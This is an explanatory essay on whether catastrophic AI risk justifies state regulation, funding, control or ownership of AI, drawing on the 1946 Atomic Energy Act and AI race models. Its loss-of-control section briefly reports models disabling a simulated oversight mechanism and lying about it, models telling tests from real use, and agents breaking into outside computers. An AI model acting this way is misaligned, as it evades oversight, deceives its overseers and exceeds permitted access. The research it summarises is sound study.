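# Catastrophic AI risk as a reason for state involvement in AI

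## The argument from catastrophic risk to state involvement

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that advanced artificial intelligence causes harm on the scale of mass death or lasting loss of human control, through misuse, accident, loss of control or conflict. People who think this chance is substantial often conclude that governments must get involved in AI, but they disagree about how. Some want legal rules for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose systems. Others want the government to fund safety research, direct the companies, or run its own laboratory. The disagreement became pressing in 2026, when AI agents being tested broke into outside organisations' computers and the White House signed an accord with leading developers.

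The argument for each kind of state involvement depends on claims about markets, the type of harm and the state itself, as well as on the danger from AI. For example, someone can consistently believe that AI might kill millions of people and still oppose any public ownership of AI companies.

### Four sources of catastrophe

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) groups the dangers under four sources. Malicious use covers people who deliberately use AI to cause large-scale harm. In an AI race, competition pushes companies or armies to deploy unsafe systems, even though nobody gains from the result. Organisational risks are accidents that happen when fallible institutions handle complicated technology. The fourth source, "rogue AIs", is what most writers call loss of control: AI systems act against their operators' intentions, and nobody can reliably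 correct or stop them.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on most of these dangers, with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. It covers evidence up to December 2025 and makes no policy recommendations.

Among misuse risks, those involving biology cause the most worry. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and equipment to create a new pathogen, and they argue that the chance of an engineered pandemic grows in proportion to that number. AI assistance could multiply the number. Bengio and colleagues report that one OpenAI model, o3, outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols, and that several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their new models would help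 novices make weapons. But besides knowledge, a novice needs equipment, regulated materials and manual skill, and trials comparing people with and without AI assistance have been small, with mixed results. The evidence on cyberattacks is firmer, since criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use AI in their operations, but it is unclear whether AI helps attackers or defenders more.

In this assessment, Bengio and colleagues treat racing as an obstacle to managing the other risks rather than as a separate risk, because a company that delays a release for more tests may lose customers to a less careful rival, and a government may hesitate to impose tests that foreign competitors escape. In a race dynamic, which researchers have modelled mathematically since the 2010s, rivals cut safety work because each fears that another will finish first. Treating racing as an obstacle seems better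 than listing it separately, since it harms people by making misuse, accidents and loss of control more likely.

Organisational accidents have no heading of their own either, and the nearest category is malfunction. Developers often cannot explain what a model does or predict how it will fail, and AI agents, which act on their own, leave people fewer chances to intervene. Hendrycks and colleagues focus on the institution instead, citing Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and the Challenger space shuttle disaster as precedents. They worry that a company could accidentally leak a model, have one stolen, or suppress staff concerns.

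Opinion is most divided on loss of control. Bengio and colleagues define it strictly, as a situation in which regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. They say it can happen only if AI systems are able to undermine human control, tend to use that ability, and are deployed where they can do damage. The tendency can arise without malice. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, because it had learned a goal that matched the intended one only during training. In another laboratory test, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of 2025 lacked the abilities for loss of control but were improving in the relevant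 areas. Experts disagreed about whether human extinction was a plausible outcome. These findings and opinions all predate the break-ins of 2026.

### Four forms of state involvement

Regulation, such as the European Union's AI Act, sets rules for every developer within its scope. Public funding pays for work that companies would not do or would not share. For instance, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) studies the dangers of advanced models and publishes software that other testers can use.

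Control over private developers goes further than regulation because the state directs particular companies' decisions, such as whom they supply, how they guard their models and whether they release one. In this context, Americans most often cite the Defense Production Act, a 1950 US law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Direct participation means that the state develops the technology itself, as the United States did with the atomic bomb in the Manhattan Project. The state can do this by founding a laboratory or by nationalizing a company, which means taking ownership of the company or its key assets. The boundary between control and participation is blurred, and some writers use the term "soft nationalization" when the state gradually gains control through contracts, rules and security demands while ownership stays private.

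Governments have two main reasons for getting involved in AI. The risk rationale is the claim that the state must act because AI could cause a catastrophe. The advantage rationale is the claim that the state must act so that its country leads rivals in military or economic power. One way to tell them apart is to imagine that the country has no rivals. The advantage rationale would no longer apply, but the risk rationale would still hold, though it would be a little weaker because there would be no race.

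The two rationales can support the same measure. For example, guarding a model against theft keeps it from both terrorists and a competitor's army. But the rationales conflict over speed. Bengio and colleagues note that a country may have to choose between advancing its own AI and imposing safety measures that slow the work.

Political scientists use the word securitization for the process that turns an issue into a security threat and so justifies exceptional measures. It requires persuading an audience that something it values faces a threat to its survival, but the threat need not be real. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) treats talk of existential risk from AI as a securitizing move that mobilises attention, authority and resources.

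The argument for state involvement then depends heavily on whose survival is at stake. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) coded 25 American texts from government, technical organisations and the press. The technical organisations mostly described a threat to humanity, which calls for cooperation between states, while some of the government texts described a threat from adversaries. The code for militarization appeared with the code for an adversary 18 times and never with the code for catastrophe. Regulation appeared with catastrophe 19 times and with an adversary once. The sample is small and the researchers chose it themselves, so this is weak evidence, but the pattern closely fits the division between the two rationales.

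### The premises

Written out, the risk rationale has four premises.

1. Advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and the chance is not negligible.
2. Measures exist, or researchers could find them, that would lower this chance by enough to justify their cost.
3. Private developers, left to themselves, will not take enough of these measures.
4. A state that steps in would do better, even after counting the new dangers that its involvement creates.

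If all four premises hold, some state involvement makes sense. Which kind depends on why private effort falls short, and each form of involvement needs its own further premise about why it does.

**One argument for state funding is that safety research is a public good.** Any developer can use a finding without leaving less of it for others, and whoever made the finding cannot collect payment from everyone it protects, so companies will do too little of this research. Academic groups cannot rebuild a leading model to check a company's claims, because developing one costs hundreds of millions of dollars. But only some safety research is a public good in this sense. Customers will pay for a model that invents fewer facts, so companies already have reasons to work on reliability, and a technique that makes a model more dependable may also make it more capable. For this reason, Hendrycks and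 colleagues stress that safety needs to improve faster than general capabilities. Public money probably does most good where a finding protects everyone but does not help a company sell its product.

One argument for regulating AI is that it can harm people who never bought it. Customers can refuse to buy unsafe AI, but the victims of an engineered pandemic would have no contract with the AI's developer. Bengio and colleagues describe this as a typical market failure, in which a developer's costs leave out part of the product's cost to society. They add that companies have even less incentive to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Lawsuits could in principle make developers pay for the harm, but it is unclear whether existing liability law can do this when a model developer, an application builder and a user all contributed to it.

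Timing is difficult for regulators because the best AI systems improve from month to month, while major laws take years. A legislature may entrench rules that do not work if it acts early, or act after the damage if it waits for conclusive evidence. The dispute over when to legislate is about premise 2, since it depends on whether anyone yet knows which measures to require.

The argument for state control is that the harm is irreversible or that thieves can take the models. Penalties after the event work fairly well when a company can stop and repair the damage, but nobody can recall a model once its weights, the learned numbers that make it up, are on thousands of private computers. Hendrycks and colleagues add that where many groups could each release something dangerous, the least cautious may determine the outcome for everyone. But irreversibility alone supports only requiring a licence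 before release, which is still a general rule. The case for directing a particular company is stronger when the threat exceeds what any company can handle alone, such as theft by a foreign intelligence service. The advantage rationale also supports directing the company in that case, for separate reasons.

**Participation** requires the premise that no private developer can be trusted or made safe by rules. This is a much stronger claim than the other three because it has to be true of every developer and every workable set of rules. Premise 4 would still need proof, because the state would hold the dangerous technology. Hendrycks and colleagues include public control of general-purpose AI among their remedies for a race. They also warn that rulers could use AI for censorship and mass surveillance and so concentrate power irreversibly, a danger that a state monopoly could well increase.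 Their three accident cases also raise doubts about public ownership, which does not remove deadlines or the habit of suppressing bad news. A Soviet state enterprise ran Chernobyl, and NASA, a government agency, launched Challenger. Only Three Mile Island was privately run.

### A worked example: limited liability

A special case of the premise about outsiders arises even when the courts work perfectly, because an injurer may be judgment-proof. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) defines an injurer as judgment-proof when it lacks the assets to compensate its victims in full. Steven Shavell's *The judgment proof problem* (1986) explains the effect on small injurers. For a man with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of damage, full insurance is a poor bargain, because 70% of the premium would cover the $70,000 that he could never be made to pay.

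The same reasoning applies to a company that could cause a catastrophe. Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that an AI company worth $1 trillion runs a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected loss to society is 1% of $10 trillion, or $100 billion. The company can lose no more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion. Now suppose a safety measure costs $30 billion and halves the risk.

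| Illustrative figures, $ billion | Society | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without the measure | 100 | 10 |
| Expected loss with the measure | 50 | 5 |
| Saving | 50 | 5 |
| Cost of the measure | 30 | 30 |
| Net result | +20 | −25 |

The company will not buy the measure, even if its managers understand the danger perfectly. More generally, let D be the damage, W the company's worth (smaller than D), and Δp the reduction in the chance of disaster. Society should pay up to Δp × D for a measure, but the company will pay only up to Δp × W. The company will therefore reject measures priced between those two amounts, here $5 billion and $50 billion, even though society would benefit from them. The company would need to be worth $6 trillion for a $30 billion measure to pay for itself.

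Companies do have other reasons for caution, since their executives would suffer in a catastrophe like everyone else and they may want to protect their reputations. The example also assumes that everybody knows the 1% figure, whereas experts on loss of control disagree about whether the chance is large enough to consider. Still, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites empirical studies of environmental liability that found strong evidence of this distortion.

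The state could secure the net gain of $20 billion without owning the company. It could require the measure, if the regulator knew which measure to require. Compulsory insurance could work without that knowledge. An insurer that covered the whole $10 trillion would have to charge at least $100 billion, or $50 billion with the measure in place, so the company would spend $30 billion on the measure to save $50 billion on its premium. The law would have to compel the company to buy insurance, because a judgment-proof company has no reason to insure against losses that it would never pay.

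Insurance also has weaknesses. According to *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005), compulsory cover tends to make people more careful if insurers can observe their level of care, and less careful otherwise. This is a serious problem for AI because Bengio and colleagues found that tests before release do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use, and that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. An insurer who relied on those tests could badly misprice the risk.

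The size of the possible losses is a further problem. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), which takes nuclear power as its model, proposes strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for AI developers, up to a cap well above what they could pay themselves, with compulsory insurance. In the illustrative case, a cap of $3 trillion, three times the company's worth, would be too low, because the safety measure would cost $30 billion and save only $15 billion in premiums. The cap would have to reach $6 trillion for the savings to match the cost, and it is hard to see which insurers could cover that sum. Insurers would also charge nothing for the risk of human extinction, since nobody would be left to file a claim, so the example suggests that the very worst outcomes would still require rules.

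A state faces the same problem. If a quarter of the damage would fall on the company's home country, a government that counted only its own citizens' losses would value the measure at $12.5 billion, and it would neither pay $30 billion for it nor require the company to. The measure would look worthwhile to that government only if at least 60% of the damage fell at home. The government has a stronger incentive than the company, which values the measure at $5 billion, but still a much weaker one than the world as a whole needs. If it owned the company, it would make the same calculation, and the benefits of finishing ahead of its rivals would count against the measure.

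*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that states have an obligation under international law to regulate AI because the risk is catastrophic. Such an obligation would affect a government's decisions only if other states could impose serious consequences for ignoring it.

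## The atomic precedent, 1945 to 1954

People who want the state to build or own advanced AI often cite the atomic bomb. The United States developed the bomb in a government project and then put the whole field under public ownership. American officials wanted both to prevent a catastrophe and to keep a military lead, and in 1946 they had to decide how much of that lead to give up for safety. The events that followed are some of the best evidence on whether a state handles a dangerous technology well after taking control of it.

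### How the state came to own atomic energy

When the Second World War began, physicists in several countries already knew that an atomic bomb was possible in theory. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), Britain started the first concerted programme and later joined the American Manhattan Project as a junior partner. The German and Japanese programmes did not get far.

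Late in 1942 the Manhattan Project was still mostly a plan on paper, but by June 1944 it employed 125,310 people, according to a once-secret personnel report cited in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013). Because turnover was high, Wellerstein estimates that about half a million people worked on the bomb before the war ended, or one American in 250. The project cost about $2 billion, a little under 1% of what the country spent on the war. The U.S. Department of Energy, in *Manhattan Project Background Information and Preservation Work*, gives slightly higher figures of 130,000 workers and $2.2 billion. Most of the workers built or ran the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, which made fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that explodes in a bomb. Los Alamos, where scientists designed the weapon, employed at most a couple of thousand people.

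The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* moved the atomic programme from the Army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, whose five members the president appointed with the Senate's consent. The Commission took ownership of all fissile material in the country and every plant that could make enough of it for a bomb. Private citizens could not make atomic weapons, and they needed a licence to trade in uranium ore. But the Commission could pay private companies to run its plants, as the Army had done during the war.

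Congress also created a category of "restricted data", which covered all information about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material or using it for power, unless the Commission decided that publication was harmless. A physicist's new calculation on these subjects was therefore secret from the moment it was made. The Act was the first American statute to set up a programme for restricting the spread of information, according to a history published by the Federation of American Scientists. Anyone who passed on restricted data with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty. Congress banned the exchange of information on industrial uses with other countries until it was satisfied that enforceable international safeguards existed. The ban applied even to Britain, which had helped to build the bomb.

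### The plan for an international monopoly

American officials disagreed about how long their atomic monopoly would last. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed wartime science policy, predicted in September 1944 that the lead would last three or four years at most (Atomic Archive, *The Manhattan Project*). General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, thought the Soviet Union would need another one to two decades to build a bomb (Carnegie Endowment, 2005). If Bush and Conant were right, it made sense to trade the monopoly for international control while it was still worth something, but Groves's estimate gave much less reason to hurry.

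The most detailed plan for such a trade was *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report after the two officials who oversaw it. The report argued that it was unrealistic to rely on a treaty that merely outlawed the bomb, and that inspectors could not make such a treaty safe. It attributed the danger to competition between nations over atomic energy, so it proposed taking the dangerous work away from nations.

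The Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The Authority would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium, and run the mines and refineries. It would also own the reactors and separation plants that could make material for bombs, and conduct research on atomic explosives. Nations and companies could do the less dangerous work under licence, such as running small research reactors and, later, power stations, using fuel leased from the Authority.

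The arrangement's main advantage was that it made cheating easier to recognise. If only the Authority could mine uranium, a mine run by anyone else would be proof of a violation, whereas if nations could mine it for peaceful purposes, inspectors would have to work out where all the ore was going. The Authority could also choose plant designs that were easy to audit, and its inspectors would understand the technology because they or their colleagues were developing it. It would spread its plants among countries so that no nation would gain a decisive advantage if the scheme collapsed.

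Part of the plan depended on "denaturing" the leased fuel so that nobody could use it in a weapon. The consultants expected this to work, but Zaidi and Dafoe note that it is not possible. Without denaturing, licensed power stations would have needed much closer supervision.

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed to represent the United States, presented a revised version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. In his speech, which Atomic Archive reprints as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he kept the Authority but put more emphasis on punishment. The treaty would set penalties for offences such as illegally possessing a bomb or seizing one of the Authority's plants, and no country could use its veto in the UN Security Council to protect an offender. Baruch argued there would be no time for long debate, because a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months.

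Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that the ban come first and measures to enforce it only afterwards, according to a history by OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office.

| | American proposal | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Set up international control in stages, starting with a survey of raw materials | Ban the production, possession and use of atomic weapons |
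| Existing American bombs | Dispose of them once the control system works | Destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Dangerous plants | Under the Authority's management | Under national control |
| Punishment | Set by treaty, with no veto | Set by each country's own laws, with the veto intact |

Each side was asking the other to take the first risk. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the early survey would have revealed Soviet secrets while the United States gave up little, so the Americans could have abandoned the process halfway and lost little. The Soviet plan would have disarmed the only country with atomic bombs before anyone could check whether others were building them. The veto probably mattered less, though it got much of the attention. The only real sanction against a great power was war, which a great power could not stop by voting against it.

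The Soviet Union had other reasons to refuse. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. His foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, denounced the plan as a device for preserving the American monopoly. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, shows that Soviet officials later moved towards accepting inspection. A scientific adviser warned in October 1946 that Soviet officials seemed to oppose any verification, and in November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection within the Security Council system. But this shift probably had more to do with public opinion than with a wish for agreement. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his.

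In December 1946, ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. Zaidi and Dafoe think its failure was overdetermined, since the American and Soviet governments distrusted each other and by mid-1946 both were negotiating mainly for propaganda. A fairer plan might also have failed, so the episode is weak evidence against international control in general.

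### Private reactors under licence

The US government's full monopoly on atomic energy at home lasted only eight years. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949 and a thermonuclear device, an early form of hydrogen bomb, in August 1953. According to *Atomic Energy Acts*, an encyclopedia article, extreme secrecy then seemed outdated, and the United States needed allies more than it needed to keep information from them. Republicans, who now had a majority on the congressional committee for atomic energy, had always wanted private companies to own and develop nuclear facilities.

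Under the new law, private firms could build and run reactors with a licence from the Commission. Congress (1954) provided for construction permits, hearings, judicial review and the power to revoke a licence. But the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* kept fissile material in government ownership, so firms ran their reactors on fuel they did not own. The state also remained the only maker of nuclear weapons.

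The timing suggests that the monopoly had served more to protect an American lead than to reduce risk. Atomic war was more dangerous in 1954 than in 1946, because two hostile countries could now wage it, so the Soviet tests would have been a poor reason to relax a monopoly meant mainly to limit danger. Relaxing it made sense if its main purpose was to protect a lead that had since shrunk. This evidence is not conclusive, since legislators could reasonably have believed that licences were enough to make civilian reactors safe.

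### What the monopoly achieved

The Manhattan Project's secrecy failed against the most important rival, the Soviet Union. Declassified records show that Soviet spying on the project advanced Moscow's own programme (Fortune, 2023). The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test, so Bush and Conant's forecast was far more accurate than Groves's. It is hard to say how much time the spies saved. Wellerstein cites estimates that the Soviet programme employed about 600,000 people in total, and an effort that large would probably have produced a bomb eventually without stolen secrets. The wartime spying also came before the 1946 Act, so it is evidence about the project's secrecy rather than about the law.

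There is less evidence on safety, partly because there was no private bomb industry to compare with the public one. Congress told the Commission to put health protections in its research contracts and to take back material from anyone who ignored its safety standards. But the Commission was also responsible for making bombs, so in its own plants it had to enforce safety even when that conflicted with its production targets. Secrecy made outside scrutiny harder. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers had predicted, and fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. Congress abolished the Commission in 1974 and gave reactor regulation to a separate agency.

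The monopoly did not stop the arms race. Zaidi and Dafoe give a combined American and Soviet stockpile of fewer than 20 warheads in 1947, more than 100 in 1949 and more than 10,000 by 1959. Britain tested a bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. A national monopoly can end competition between a country's own companies, but it does not control foreign governments, which may respond by building monopolies of their own.

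State control probably helped keep nuclear weapons out of private hands. No company or terrorist group is known to have built one. But much of the reason is that the physics and engineering of making fissile material are difficult, even without legal restrictions.

### How far the analogy with AI holds

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, covering early attempts at control, international strategy, international institutions and domestic safety rules. Critics of the analogy say the two technologies are too different. Hatz replies that the comparison can still be useful because it supplies concepts and examples of failed policies to avoid, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. These are good reasons to study nuclear history but not to copy its institutions, which is closer to what people later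 proposed when they called for a Manhattan Project for AI.

Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to fissile material. They are physical objects, developers need large numbers of them, and only a few companies can make them. Some researchers in Hatz's review therefore think governments could verify an AI agreement by tracking chips, if they developed the methods early enough. But chips are harder to detect than uranium or plutonium because they are not radioactive. Trained models can also be copied. Every new bomb requires more fissile material, whereas someone who steals a model's weights can run it with far fewer chips than its developer needed to train it.

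The central idea of the Acheson-Lilienthal report also applies poorly to AI. An unauthorised uranium mine could be proof of cheating because uranium had few commercial uses in 1946. A building full of AI chips might be used to train a dangerous model, but it might equally be serving an ordinary business's customers. Inspectors would have to find out what the chips were being used for, and the consultants of 1946 thought that kind of inspection would fail. An international authority could avoid the problem only by owning all the large clusters of chips, which would mean taking over much harmless commerce.

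A state monopoly on AI would also cost the economy more than one on atomic energy did, because AI has so many uses. In the 1940s nobody knew what atomic energy would be worth to the economy, and only a few places used it, so Congress gave up little by keeping it in public hands. Businesses around the world already use AI. Military incentives differ too. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can retaliate after a surprise attack, while AI has no obvious point at which further progress stops being valuable. A country that is ahead in AI may therefore have less reason to stop, although the superpowers did not stop at a modest number of nuclear weapons either.

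Atomic energy also differs from AI in who paid for the technology at the start. By 1946 the American government already owned the bombs, the main plants and much of the relevant knowledge, so the Atomic Energy Act mostly transferred property from one part of the state to another. Private companies have led the development of AI, so a government that wanted the same control would have to buy or seize them and then persuade their staff to stay. The Manhattan Project shows that a state with money and a wartime workforce can build a new technology quickly, but it is much weaker evidence that a state can take over an existing industry without damaging it.

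The failure of secrecy applies more readily to AI. According to Hatz, Ord (2022) argues in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that key ideas would leak even with security as tight as at Los Alamos. Rivals would stay close behind, and the leader would have little time to make its system safe. Ord therefore rejects some people's suggestion to leave much of the work on AI safety until powerful systems are close, when researchers will understand them better. The argument seems even stronger for AI than for the bomb, since much AI research is public and the field is already international.

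The licensing system of 1954 is a closer match for domestic AI policy than the monopoly of 1946, because it dealt with private companies that wanted to sell something useful. Hatz finds that researchers who study nuclear safety regulation are fairly optimistic about adapting it to AI. One proposal would require a developer to show that certain risks are below a set limit before going ahead, as a nuclear operator must. These risks are hard to measure in AI. Engineers can calculate much of how a reactor will behave, but AI models are still too poorly understood for that, so a regulator could demand proof of safety that companies don't yet know how to provide.

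## Models of a technology race and the case for preventive control, 2013 to 2021

Manhattan Project scientists took risks partly because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Calculations showed this was improbable, but Teller and his colleagues stayed worried until after the first test, as Emery-Xu, Park and Trager recount in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023). Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to act, later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail.

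From 2013, researchers used game theory to study technology races, mostly with AI in mind. Their models are relevant to the claim that private developers will not take enough precautions on their own. The models also apply to states, since a government that takes over AI development may then be racing other governments.

### Why rivals cut safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) set out a simple model that several later researchers extended. Teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. When µ is large, capability mostly decides the race,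 but when µ is small, a reckless team can easily overtake a more capable one.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The winner suffers from a disaster as much as anyone else, so these teams have no limited liability to make them careless. They cut safety anyway, because a careful team may lose to a careless one. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team would gain by departing alone. They do this for teams that know nobody's capability (not even their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. For µ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

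| What teams know | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 50% | 80% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 67% | 83% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

Enmity raises the risk in every row. Adding teams also raises it, except when each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With e = 0.5 and µ = 5, the chance of disaster is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five.

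Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams do not know where they stand. Such a team cannot tell whether cutting safety would win it the race or only add risk to a race it would have won anyway. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to this position, because the researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Frontier developers now publish test results for their models, so their situation is probably closer to the case in which everyone's capability is public, although they may keep their strongest systems hidden.

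### How much safety a leader can afford

Suppose that capabilities are public and the leader is ahead of the second team by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win by setting its own safety just below s − d. Its AI would then work with a probability of about s − d, which is therefore what winning is worth to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e) × s. It will hold back only if

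s − d ≤ (1 − e) × s,

which simplifies to s ≤ d/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses s = d/e, or 1 if d/e is greater than 1.

Armstrong and colleagues give this result. Emery-Xu and colleagues also obtain it, as a limiting case of a more general model, and find that the second team's safety level is (1 − e) times the leader's. At that level the two scores are equal, so the leader would lose if it took any more care. The derivation also shows that the enmity that matters is the follower's, since the leader is guarding against a follower desperate enough to undercut it.

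For example, suppose two firms in the same country are 0.1 apart, a foreign rival is 0.3 behind the leader, and e = 0.5. The leader's safety is then only 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. If the government merges the two firms and the merged firm is as capable as the old leader, its nearest rival is 0.3 behind, so its safety rises to 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%.

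But the foreign rival might mind losing to a state more than losing to a company, because a state could turn the technology directly into military power. If state ownership raised enmity, e, to 1, safety would be only 0.3 and the chance of disaster 70%. This increase in e is an illustrative assumption. Armstrong and colleagues give all teams the same enmity and do not discuss who owns them.

| Illustrative case | Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
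|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two domestic firms | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| Merged firm, enmity unchanged | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| Merged firm, state ownership raises enmity | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| The same, but with a closer foreign rival | 0.15 | 1 | 0.15 | 85% |

In this model, a merger lowers the risk only if it increases the lead by a larger factor than it increases enmity. The first three rows make the merger look better than it otherwise would because the foreign rival is so far behind. Averaged over all possible capabilities, with µ = 1 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster with three teams is 53%. Merging two of them lowers this to 42% if enmity stays the same but raises it to 67% if enmity rises to 1. The merger stops lowering the risk once enmity passes about 0.69, so a moderate increase in foreign hostility could cancel the safety gained at home.

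Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging groups to merge, building trust between nations, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims. A hostile merger would achieve the first at the expense of the others, which is a serious difficulty for the 2024 and 2025 proposals to merge AI developers.

A binding safety rule would do better than a merger in this model. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model and shows that, before a team knows its place in the race, its expected payoff is proportional to the expected level of safety. With two teams, public capabilities, µ = 1 and e = 1, expected safety is one third and each team expects a payoff of one sixth. If a rule compelled both to be completely safe, the more capable team would still win, but each team's expected payoff would triple to one half. The teams should therefore welcome a rule that binds all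 of them. A government can impose such a rule on firms in its own territory, but it needs an agreement to bind foreign ones.

Nobody can measure enmity or capability on these scales, so the percentages are useful only for comparing situations. The model also leaves out much of what states can do. The second team can respond to falling behind only by cutting safety, whereas a real government could attack the leader's project. Later proposals for deterrence by sabotage depend on that option.

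### Luck, waiting and safer technology

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins. Real research involves luck, so Emery-Xu and colleagues add a number m that sets how decisive a lead is. The chance that a team with score k beats a team with score k′ is 1/(1 + exp(−m(k − k′))). A team that is 0.1 ahead wins 52% of the time if m = 1, 73% if m = 10 and 99% if m = 50. Races are usually more dangerous when m is high, because giving up a little safety then greatly increases a team's chance of winning.

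This changes the result about information. When everyone's capability is public, distant followers learn that they have little chance and stop taking risks, but close rivals learn how close they are and cut safety further. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the harm outweighs the benefit only in very decisive races. In one of their simulations, with high enmity, public information was safer than private information until m reached about 6.

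The researchers illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the United States rushed to build its own missiles. By 1961, when it discovered the mistake, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. The example shows how a false belief about a rival can drive a race, but it is a weak test of the model because the researchers chose their historical cases to illustrate the model's predictions. The United States also responded mainly by building more missiles, which is different from building unsafe ones.

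They also find that if the loser's technology can cause a disaster too, every team takes less care, because its own precautions protect it from only part of the danger. This fits AI fairly well, since a company need not be the leader to release a dangerous model. In another of their results, a state that cares greatly about avoiding disaster still cuts back on safety when it races a state that cares less.

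In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model states that can, in each period, deploy a technology or wait until they understand its dangers better. States can also choose between a powerful version and a safer, weaker one. Stafford and colleagues find that research that makes a technology safer can increase the overall danger, because states may then use a riskier version than they would have used before.

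Suppose, for example, that a state can deploy a cautious or a fast version of a weapon. The cautious version wins the race half the time and carries a 5% risk of disaster if it wins, while the fast version wins 80% of the time and carries a 40% risk. The rival's version is safe, and e = 0.5. The cautious version is worth 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.725 to the state, and the fast one is worth 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.58. The state therefore chooses the cautious version, and the overall chance of disaster is 2.5%.

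If researchers then halve the risk of the fast version to 20%, its value rises to 0.74, so the state switches to it and the overall chance of disaster increases to 16%. The researchers would have to cut the fast version's risk to about 3% to make the world as safe as it was before their work. Safety research does lower the risk when enmity is so high that the state is already using the riskiest version, because the state has nothing worse to switch to. The example suggests that public funding for safety works better alongside limits on what developers may deploy.

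Stafford and colleagues also argue that a longer lead is not always safer. When enmity is high and the follower is still fairly capable, the follower may gamble on an unsafe technology because it sees no other way to win. The danger can then fall if the follower catches up. They compare this to a foot race. Runners far behind give up, and runners who are level have a fair chance without cheating, but a runner slightly behind may be able to win only by cutting a corner. A merger that left a hostile foreign rival in that position might therefore be more dangerous than the 2013 model implies.

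Some experimental evidence supports this. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and participants also responded to what their opponents had just done. However, players in a laboratory game have far less at stake than governments do. One way to deal with a frustrated follower is to offer it benefits for staying out of the race. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager analyse pacts in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return, much as the nuclear powers promised help with civilian energy to countries that renounced the bomb.

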